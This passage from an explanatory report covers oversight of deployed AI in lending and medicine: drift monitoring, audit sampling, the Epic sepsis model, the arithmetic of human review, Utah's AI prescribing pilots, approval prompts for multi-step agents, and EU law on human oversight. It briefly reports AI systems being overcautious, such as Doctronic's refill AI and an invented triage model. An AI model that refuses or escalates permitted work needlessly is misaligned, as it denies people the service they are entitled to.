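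The team then looks at **outputs**. Suppose the model normally refuses 30% of applicants and one month refuses 38%. Riskier people may have applied, or a data feed may have broken. The team can't tell which from the refusal rate alone, but the increase is a reason to investigate.

Outcomes show whether a bank's credit model predicted defaults correctly, and checking them takes two measures. Discrimination is how well the model ranks risky applicants above safe ones. Calibration is how closely its probabilities match real frequencies. If a recession doubles everyone's risk, the ranking stays the same and discrimination still looks fine. But an applicant whom the model gives a 6% chance of default now has a 12% chance, and the bank approves a loan on which it should expect to lose money. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in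 which calibration deteriorated while discrimination stayed relatively stable.

Monitoring teams should measure performance separately for each subgroup. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, device generation or patient group. The bank's validator found the problem with self-employed borrowers by analysing them separately, and the monitoring team should repeat that analysis every quarter. However, a team that tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should confirm a surprising result on new data before rebuilding anything.

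**Overrides** are the fifth thing to monitor. A former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, which runs a national virtual care service, told Pulse+IT that feedback from clinicians' overrides was one of its most valuable governance mechanisms for AI triage. The override rate alone is ambiguous, because it may rise when the model gets worse or when new staff trust it less, and it may fall to almost nothing when the model improves or when reviewers stop checking. So the team has to examine individual cases, including some that reviewers accepted.

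### The population stability index

Banks often measure drift in a model's inputs with the population stability index (PSI). It compares the make-up of the current population with that of the data used to build the model. The analyst divides a characteristic into groups and finds each group's share in the development data (q) and its share now (P). The index adds up one term for each group:

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q)

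Here ln is the natural logarithm. A group whose share hasn't changed adds zero, and any change, up or down, adds a positive amount. In the invented bank, self-employed people took out 4% of the past loans and make up 15% of this year's applicants:

| Group | q | P | P − q | ln(P / q) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.322 | 0.1454 |
| Everyone else | 0.96 | 0.85 | −0.11 | −0.122 | 0.0134 |
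| **PSI** | | | | | **0.1588** |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The bank's PSI of 0.16 therefore counts as small, although the self-employed share has almost quadrupled and the model predicts 5% defaults in a group where 9% default. The index measures only how far the population has shifted, not how well the model works for the new applicants. It can also stay at zero through a recession if the same kinds of people apply and more of them default.

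du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, add that the fixed thresholds ignore the size of the sample and the number of groups, and that the index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period. Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness. In their example of two samples of 100,000 customers, a shift from 50% to 50.5% male is highly significant statistically and of no practical interest.

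Another measure compares the largest relative change in any group's share of applicants with a limit that the bank sets according to the stakes. For the self-employed, the change is 0.11 / 0.04, or 275%, which would exceed any sensible limit. But tiny groups can exceed the limit easily, since a group that grows from 0.1% to 0.3% of applicants has changed by 200%. A bank would do well to calculate both measures.

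An alarm also does not identify its cause. In another of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file for marketing. This adds an enquiry to each file, so a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign gives everyone a worse score, though nobody has become a greater risk.

### Why outcomes are hard to observe

Drift measures matter partly because the bank cannot check its predictions quickly. It has to wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults within two years, and by then it may have lent another $1.8 billion using the same model. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier but rougher signal.

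When doctors in a hospital successfully act on a model's warnings, the model can appear less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat them all and only 15 deteriorate. The model's predictions now look wrong in 85 cases instead of 60. If the developers retrain it on these records, it will underestimate the risk that the warning signs indicate. El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues that demonstrated this effect and showed that monitoring that accounts for it could prevent harmful retraining.

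One way around the problem is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. In El Arab and colleagues' review, one model's performance fell markedly in its first silent trial. Silent trials suit the period before launch better than the years after it, because clinicians need to see the output once the hospital is using the tool.

Lenders face a different gap, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using simulated applicants, whose outcomes were all known. When they tested a scoring model on previously accepted applicants, about 1.4% of the loans it would approve appeared to go bad. On a representative sample of all applicants, the figure was about 21%. The simulation was harsh, since it assumed that only 30% of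 applicants were good risks.

Kozodoi and colleagues also had real data from the lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random. On this data, testing only on accepted borrowers typically misjudged the bad rate by 3.6 percentage points. Including rejected applicants in the test reduced the error to 1.3 points. Their method draws a likely outcome for each rejected applicant from an existing score, repeats the draw many times and averages the results. Using rejected applicants to train the model helped less. The best training method cut the bad rate among approved loans from 23.9% to 22.1%, while treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%.

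Human overrides make the gap harder to fill. If loan officers refuse people because of court judgments that the model's data don't include, the accepted and refused applicants differ in a way the data don't record. This is another reason to make officers record why they override the model.

The most direct solution is to approve at random a few of the applicants the model would refuse. If the bank earns $600 on a good loan and loses $5,400 on a bad one, as before, lending to 200 such people with an average default risk of 20% would cost about $120,000, which a bank with $60 billion in assets can afford. But about 40 of them would default and damage their credit records, so the bank should keep the loans small and exclude the applicants at greatest risk.

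### Outcomes analysis, effective challenge and audit

SR 26-2 uses the term **outcomes analysis** for comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes to assess its performance against its objectives and business use. One form is back-testing, which applies the model to past cases with known results. If results persistently fall outside the limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

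**Effective challenge** is critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, the people doing this should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. A challenge is not effective if, for example, an analyst shows the head of lending that the model underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers, and the head of lending thanks the analyst but changes nothing.

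People often use "validation", "monitoring" and "audit" loosely for any kind of checking. The differences lie in the question and in who answers it:

| Activity | Question | Who does it | Example for the default model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Does the model work for its stated use? | Qualified people able to judge it objectively | Test it on 20,000 newer loans before launch |
| Monitoring | Does it still work? | The model's owner or a risk team | Compare predicted and actual defaults every quarter |
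| Internal audit | Do the bank's controls work, and do staff follow them? | The bank's own auditors | Check whether anyone acted on the last four monitoring reports |
| External audit | Can outsiders rely on the bank's claims? | An outside firm or certifier | Check those claims against the bank's records |

If the PSI stays above 0.25 for three quarters and nobody investigates, monitoring has worked, because the reports contain the warning, but the response has failed. Internal audit should find that failure. Under SR 26-2, internal auditors generally don't repeat the validation. They judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff carry out its policies. An external auditor is more independent of the bank's managers, but the bank usually pays the fee and negotiates the scope, so a reader of the audit report should check which models it covered.

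Providers have a parallel duty, called post-market monitoring, to follow a product's performance after sale. The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and the deployer to monitor its use and tell the provider about risks. The provider and deployer depend on each other's information because the provider can compare results across many hospitals, but only the hospital knows what happened to the patient.

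In 2026 Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, reviewed AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. It found a general lack of post-market feedback, "scope creep", and AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). After a year of talks with vendors, the regulator moved to compliance action against organisations that haven't sought approval for scribes that work as medical devices.

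### What a clean audit sample proves

An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen loan files and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all files contain an error, but cannot rule out a lower error rate. If 1% of files contained an error, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives approximately the upper limit on the error rate when no errors are found, such as the 1.5% limit for the bank's 200 test memos. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases without an error. One error among the 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

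The limit is much looser for subgroups. About 45 of the 300 applicants would be self-employed, and finding no errors in 45 files is compatible with an error rate as high as 6.4% in that group. An auditor who wants a tighter limit for self-employed applicants should sample more of them.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors notice only 80% of errors, the limit for 300 apparently clean files rises from 1% to about 1.2%. An audit department can estimate the share its auditors notice by planting known errors among the files.

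This kind of sampling works for faults that a reviewer can identify in a single file, such as a wrongly entered income or a missing reason for an override, but not for judging the default predictions. If a borrower with a 5% predicted risk defaults, the prediction could still be correct, because about one in 20 such borrowers would be expected to default. Judging the probabilities requires outcomes analysis on a large group of borrowers.

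### Monitoring in practice

Published evidence on how hospitals monitor AI is thin. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026, screened 628 records and found 18 studies that met their criteria. Only some of these followed a system in live use. Most came from high-income countries, and radiology was the dominant specialty. An earlier scoping review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, included 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The one guideline it found gave limited guidance on metrics and statistical methods.

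The live studies suggest that monitoring can find problems worth fixing. One team linked false alarms to the make of scanner and to image artefacts, and another found routing failures, then changed the routing rules and replaced a model. But El Arab and colleagues left out unpublished reports and documents from regulators and vendors, so their review would miss a hospital that monitors its AI carefully but doesn't publish a paper about it. The review is therefore better evidence that researchers know little about monitoring than that hospitals do little of it.

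In a survey of US hospitals using 2023 data (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025), 61% of those with predictive models said they had evaluated accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had evaluated bias. A hospital could answer yes after a single test at installation, so these figures may overstate how many hospitals monitor their models continuously. El Arab and colleagues cite a newer study by Hwang and colleagues (2026) that also found substantial differences in how hospitals evaluate and monitor AI.

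In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarised a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after launch. The summary gives no title, authors or journal for the review, so readers can't find the review or check how the reviewers chose the studies. Yesil also infers from the studies' lack of reporting on oversight that it "vanishes" when the software goes live, but a paper on how a team built and tested a model may not describe what the hospital did later. Even if all 12 hospitals had no oversight and were a random sample, the share of all hospitals with oversight could be as high as 22%, by the calculation used for audit samples.

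Checking one tool at one hospital can be more informative than any of these surveys. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an FDA-cleared tool's findings on lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CT scans. The tool and the report agreed fully on 16.0% of scans, disagreed in ways that could affect the patient's care on 52.3%, and disagreed only about minor nodules or features on 31.7%. An experienced radiologist then reviewed the 546 scans with discrepancies and sided with the original report on all but two.

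These figures are alarming, but they measure disagreement between the AI and radiologists, not the AI's error rate in detecting lung nodules. One wrong measurement was enough to count a whole scan as a disagreement, and the reviewing radiologist could see which answer came from a colleague. The categories are also doubtful. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues generally define a nodule that matters for care as at least 6 mm across, yet two of their published examples of complete disagreement are missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm. If many of the 340 scans in that category are similar, 52.3% is too high. However, the radiologists could see the AI's results when they wrote their reports, which would tend to increase agreement. A hospital with this tool has good reason to test it on its own scans and to measure sensitivity and false alarms separately.

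### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of this kind came to light in 2021 and involved a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early antibiotics can save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, had built the model, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it with little independent evidence of its accuracy.

Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 18% of stays, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. A doctor who examined every flagged patient would have seen about seven without sepsis for each one with it.

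The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that it scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic, the model's supplier, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the gap probably came from different definitions of when sepsis begins, and Epic disputed the findings. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected a much better tool.

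In 2022 Epic revised the model and recommended training the new version on each hospital's own data before use. It also made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. That dependence was a serious flaw, because a warning is of little use after the doctor has prescribed treatment. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the original model performed much worse once they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, counts the model among documented cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody is clearly responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system.

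### Do audits and certification reduce harm?

No study described here has shown that monitoring and audit reduce harm to patients. Trials have tested AI tools on patients, but El Arab and colleagues found little comparable evidence for monitoring systems and governance arrangements. Michigan's validation led to a revised model, and the Dublin study led to a repaired routing system. Both changes were improvements, but neither study measured whether fewer patients were harmed afterwards.

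The evidence on regulatory clearance is little better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde searched one American trial registry and PubMed, so some foreign or unpublished trials may be missing, but even if ten times as many devices had such outcome studies, they would make up only about 2% of the total. Clearance may still keep worse products off the market, which a count of cleared devices can't show.

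Researchers could test monitoring by having hospitals introduce it in random order and comparing the rates of missed diagnoses and delayed treatment. The trial would have to be large, because other safeguards prevent much of the harm. At the Dublin hospital, for example, radiologists had already reported every clot the software was known to have missed, so better monitoring of the software would have made little difference to those patients.

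## Where to place human review, and when it reduces errors

The Dublin radiologists caught the software's misses because the hospital had them report every scan. A bank with 40,000 loan applications a year may not have enough qualified people to check them all. It has to choose which decisions a reviewer sees, whether that happens before they take effect, and what the reviewer knows then. These choices determine which errors a reviewer could catch.

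### Who sees which decisions

In the most familiar design, a person approves every case. For example, when the AI recommends refusing a loan, the refusal goes out only after an officer confirms it. A person therefore sees every wrong output. But the officer sees the AI's answer before forming their own, so automation bias can turn approval into a formality. Reviewers also spend time on thousands of cases that nobody would dispute.

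When the AI is the second reader, a radiologist reads the scan and records a finding before the software shows its own. Neither answer has influenced the other, so a disagreement is informative. Suppose the radiologist finds 80% of clots and the software finds 65%. If their misses were unrelated, only 7% of clots would escape both. But faint clots are hard for both to detect, and if the software finds only clots that the radiologist also finds, the second reading catches no additional clots. This design saves no human time. Someone also has to settle the disagreements, and a clot is still missed if the radiologist dismisses a correct finding by the software.

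A bank can save much more time by reviewing adverse decisions only. If its model refuses 30% of 40,000 applicants, officers check the 12,000 refusals and let the 28,000 approvals take effect without review. This protects applicants from wrongful refusals but not from loans they can't repay. It also works only if people can tell in advance which kind of output does the harm. With a clot detector, "no clot" looks like the harmless result, but a patient can die if it is wrong.

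Reviewing a sample of decisions after they are made takes little work, and an organisation can use the results to correct or withdraw the system. But if 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers check 1,000 at random, they will see about 10 of the errors, and the other 90 or so will stand.

Finally, the affected person can start the review by appealing. An appeal can bring in facts that the bank lacks, since an applicant knows that their income isn't zero. But people have to learn of the decision, suspect a mistake and have time to contest it. If the bank wrongly refuses 400 applicants and one in ten appeals, appeals leave the other 360 errors unreviewed. People also have little reason to appeal against an error in their favour, or one they can't see, such as a scan wrongly reported as clear.

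### Deferral

Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, summarise a proposal of this kind by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, Rajpurkar's team found that AI assistance didn't improve accuracy on average. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

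A formal rule for deferral compares costs. For each case x, the AI should pass the case on if

C_AI(x) > C_H(x) + r

C_AI(x) is the expected cost if the AI decides: its chance of error on that case multiplied by the harm an error would do. C_H(x) is the same for the human, and r is the cost of the review. In this invented example, a wrong decision costs $1,000 and a review costs $20:

| Applicant | AI's chance of error | Officer's chance of error | Cost if AI decides | Cost if officer decides, with review | Who decides |
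|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady salary | 1% | 2% | $10 | $40 | AI |
| New job | 8% | 5% | $80 | $70 | Officer |
| Irregular income, few records | 30% | 29% | $300 | $310 | AI |

The last row is the surprising one. The AI is very unsure about this applicant, but so is the officer, and the review costs more than it gains. A cruder rule, which defers every case below a fixed level of confidence, would send this applicant to the officer for almost no benefit. (The sensible response is probably to ask for more documents.)

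Deferral fails when the AI is confident but wrong. An AI that underestimates risk for a whole group, as the bank's model did for self-employed borrowers, may also underestimate its chance of error on that group, so it keeps cases it should pass to a person. The bank can reduce this danger by requiring deferral for groups where validation found a problem, and by having people check a random sample of the cases the AI kept.

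The rule also requires r to include the full cost of a review. When officers have no spare time, reviewing one case means neglecting another, so the cost is well above $20. The bank should then rank cases by how much the officer would improve on the AI and review them in that order until time runs out.

### When review lowers the number of errors

Reviewers correct some errors and introduce others. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself add inaccuracies and bias. Whether it does so on balance depends on three rates:

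- e, the AI's error rate
- c, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct
- f, the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change

In N cases, the AI makes N·e errors. Reviewers remove N·e·c of them and add N·(1 − e)·f new ones. The total after review is therefore

N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

This is lower than N·e only if **e·c > (1 − e)·f**.

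Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly change only 2% of correct ones. They check 10,000 cases, first from an AI with a 4% error rate and then from a better one with a 1% error rate:

| | AI wrong in 4% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 400 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 240 | 60 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 160 | 40 |
| Errors the reviewers introduce | 192 | 198 |
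| **Errors after review** | **352** | **238** |

The same reviewers cut the first AI's errors by 12% but more than double the second's, because the second AI gives them fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above f / (c + f), where c is the share of errors reviewers catch and f is the share of correct outputs they spoil. Here that threshold is about 3.2%. Improving an AI can therefore turn a review step that reduced errors into one that adds them, even if the reviewers are as good as before. With the second AI, which has a 1% error rate, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would have to spoil fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 correct outputs for review to reduce errors.

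Reviewers who catch most of an AI's errors can still increase the total, because suspicious reviewers tend to change more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. If an AI makes 400 errors in 10,000 outputs, a suspicious team that catches 80% of them but changes 5% of correct outputs leaves 560 errors. A restrained team that catches only 30% but changes 0.5% of correct outputs leaves 328, fewer than either the suspicious team or the AI alone. Any report of a catch rate should therefore include the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change.

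The formula counts an error as caught only if the reviewer replaces it with the right answer. In a yes-or-no decision, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. But a pharmacist who spots a tenfold overdose may replace it with another wrong dose. The new dose may be much safer, but the number of errors stays the same because the count ignores how severe each error is.

### Counting harm

Let A be the average harm of the errors that reviewers correct, and B the average harm of the errors they introduce. Review reduces total harm only if

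e·c·A > (1 − e)·f·B

For the AI with the 1% error rate, review raised the number of errors from 100 to 238. Suppose the AI's mistakes are missed clots, each with a harm of 10 units, and the reviewers' mistakes are unnecessary extra scans, each with a harm of 1. The total harm is then 1,000 without review and 598 with it (400 from the 40 clots the reviewers also miss and 198 from the extra scans). Review reduces the total harm even though it more than doubles the number of errors. In this column, it does so whenever a corrected error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as an introduced one.

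Review can also reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm. Suppose the AI with the 4% error rate is an overcautious triage system whose errors are unnecessary urgent appointments, each with a harm of 1. The reviewers' errors are cancellations of urgent appointments that patients needed, each with a harm of 3. Review cuts the errors from 400 to 352 but raises the total harm from 400 to 736.

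The weights depend on whose harm counts. The hypothetical bank needs nine repaid loans to cover one default, so officers who review refusals can be right about eight of every nine applicants they approve and still lose the bank money. The review benefits those eight applicants, but a bank that considers only its own accounts has little reason to pay for it.

### Capacity

At three minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 cases takes 500 hours. If the cases must be reviewed within a month and each reviewer can spend 130 hours on them, the organisation needs four reviewers. If the AI has a 4% error rate, they prevent a net 48 errors, or about one for every ten hours of review. Cutting the review to one minute a case would save 333 hours, but reviewers would probably catch fewer errors.

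Deferral can do much better if the AI's uncertainty is informative. Suppose the 2,000 cases it is least sure about contain 300 of its 400 errors. Reviewing only those cases takes 100 hours. With the same catch and false override rates, reviewers correct 180 errors and introduce 34, which leaves 254. This is about 100 fewer than if they had reviewed every case, with a fifth of the work. The gain comes from leaving the other 8,000 cases alone, because the AI is wrong in only 1.25% of them and reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed.

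This depends on the AI being less certain about the cases it gets wrong. If it referred 2,000 cases at random, review would lower the total number of errors only to about 390. Deferred cases may also be harder for people. If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors in them and wrongly changed 5% of the correct outputs, 365 errors would remain. Ramesh and colleagues mention studies in which sending only the least confident cases to people raised accuracy by up to 20%, but that is an upper limit from a conference talk and a poor basis for planning, so a hospital would have to measure the effect on its own cases.

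Waiting for review can also cause harm. A loan applicant can usually wait until Monday for an answer, but a patient with a blocked artery in the brain needs urgent treatment, so triage software alerts the doctor at once and the review happens afterward.

### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

An organisation doesn't know e, c or f when it launches a system. It can start by having a person approve every case, then reduce the review as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in a one-year pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels. Patients fill out a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

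Scope limits apply throughout. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. Under the "hard stops" described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The amount of human review then falls in three stages. ABC News gives the company's account of them:

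| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

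The state's description is similar, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second, and a weekly sample in the third.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state also requires that the AI miss no hard stops. A severe adverse event pauses automatic prescribing and returns the pilot to full physician review. This last rule is especially valuable because an organisation that has cut its review staff will be reluctant to bring them back unless it has committed to doing so.

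This design suits acne creams because most of the harm from a wrong cream is mild and stops when the patient stops using it, so a review some days later can still help. The same delay would be indefensible for a blood thinner. The company also has a financial reason to be careful, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids it to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's outputs.

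If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none of the first 500 does, it could still be 0.6%. Sampling can also miss errors. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 20 are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 12% chance of including none of the 20. Reviews of side effects will find some of the errors that the sample misses, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may give up without reporting it.

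Using agreement to decide when the pilot advances creates a more serious problem. If the physicians see the AI's recommendation first and approve it out of habit, agreement rises and the pilot moves on to lighter review. Having two physicians helps only if both check carefully. It would be safer to have them choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, or to plant some wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. That figure has the same weakness unless the clinicians judged those cases before seeing the recommendations.

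Disagreement between an AI and its reviewer is also hard to interpret, because doctors disagree with each other. In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with that AI about as often as they agreed with one another, and that the AI tended to be overcautious. If two doctors would differ on 5% of cases, an AI that differs from its reviewer on 5% may be making no more errors than a doctor. Many of the reviewer's overrides would then replace one acceptable answer with another.

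One threshold in the refill pilot has already proved flawed. Doctronic originally moved to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. An AI could reach that number mostly on blood pressure tablets and then start renewing other drugs for which physicians had checked few of its prescriptions. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

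About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents at that point and no robust evidence of benefits. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the Medical Licensing Board challenged the pilot, arguing that the board was better placed to judge whether a refill met the standard of care, but the state declined to suspend it. In its reply, the state cited the physician oversight then in place. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but it is little evidence of how safe the AI will be once physicians review only a sample of renewals.

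### AI agents that take many steps

An agent can turn a single decision into a series of decisions. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) describes agents that the software company Oracle is developing to handle referrals, the letters by which one doctor sends a patient to another. Such an agent might read the letter, suggest a department, place the patient in a queue and update the record. Josephson points out that the software has a different role at each step, and that an organisation needs to know where the software only interprets information and where it may change something.

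Reviewing only the end result is risky because errors accumulate. If an agent processes a referral in 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has an 18% chance of making at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The final screen may show an appointment that looks correct but is at the wrong clinic. But if a clerk must approve every step of 50 referrals a day, the clerk has to answer 1,000 prompts. At 15 seconds each, this takes more than four hours a day, and the clerk approves nearly every step.

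The harm condition suggests where to require approval. Suppose one action in 500 is wrong. Even a clerk who catches every wrong action will cause more errors than they prevent if they also block more than about 0.2% of the good ones. Approval is therefore worthwhile mainly where a wrong action does far more harm than a needless stop, which usually means actions that nobody can undo. The agent can read letters and draft replies without approval. It can also change the record if someone can restore the old version. It should get a person's approval before it sends a letter to a patient, makes a payment, issues a prescription or deletes a file.

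Requiring approval only for irreversible steps can miss errors made in earlier, reversible ones. For example, an agent might copy the wrong bank account from an invoice into a supplier's record, then ask a week later for approval to pay that supplier. The approval screen shows the account from the record, so the approver can catch the error only if the screen also shows the invoice. Josephson rightly asks of any such review whether the reviewer can see the source, whether uncertainty is visible, and whether the reviewer can correct a suggestion before it becomes part of the workflow.

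Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that adds up. A mistaken $5 refund is too small to justify an approval prompt, but 10,000 of them cost $50,000. Limits on scope handle this better than approval. The organisation can cap the number and total value of an agent's actions per day, restrict it to certain patients or accounts, and give it access only to the tools it needs. It should enforce these limits through the agent's access permissions, not just its instructions, because an agent may misread an instruction but can't use a payment system it has no password for.

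People who see frequent approval prompts may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But someone who has approved the last dozen requests has little reason to expect the next to be different, and can't easily tell a bad request from a good one without reading it.

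Many users turn off the prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, which works only if they notice problems in time. The study also estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface were irreversible. If a hospital's agents had a similar mix, about eight of the clerk's 1,000 daily prompts would involve irreversible actions. The true number would probably be higher, since programmers can restore an old version of their code more easily than a hospital can recall a letter.

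A person can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. The clerk lets the agent move 12 named patients to the cardiology queue, and the agent asks again only if it needs to do something else. This way, the clerk makes one careful decision instead of dozens of hurried ones. But the clerk approves the plan based on what is known at the start, so the agent also has to stop when the facts change, for example if one of the 12 letters describes chest pain that began this morning.

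## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Several laws are meant to distinguish real reviewers from people who are only nominally in the loop, such as a clerk who approves a thousand prompts a day without reading them. The EU AI Act lists what a provider must make possible and whom a deployer must appoint. Under data protection laws in the EU, the UK and California, the test is instead whether a person took enough part in a decision for it to count as human.

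### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

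The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the assigned people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column applies them to the invented bank's loan-default model:

| Clause | The reviewer must be able to | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the score underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers |
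| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Notice a habit of accepting scores without opening the file |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Treat a score of 9%, with a range of 6% to 13%, as a close case |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve an applicant whom the model would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspend automatic refusals and leave applications pending |

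The safe state depends on the system. A loan application can wait, but an insulin pump that stops delivering insulin can endanger the patient, so it has to fall back on a preset dose.

Article 14 requires only that reviewers be able to do these things, so a provider can comply even if no reviewer ever overrides anything. It also does not generally require a human in the loop, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In that case, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

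The deployer's main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk, and tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them. Otherwise it may organise oversight as it likes. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. The EU has postponed both articles, so neither binds anyone before December 2027.

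### When a decision counts as automated

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

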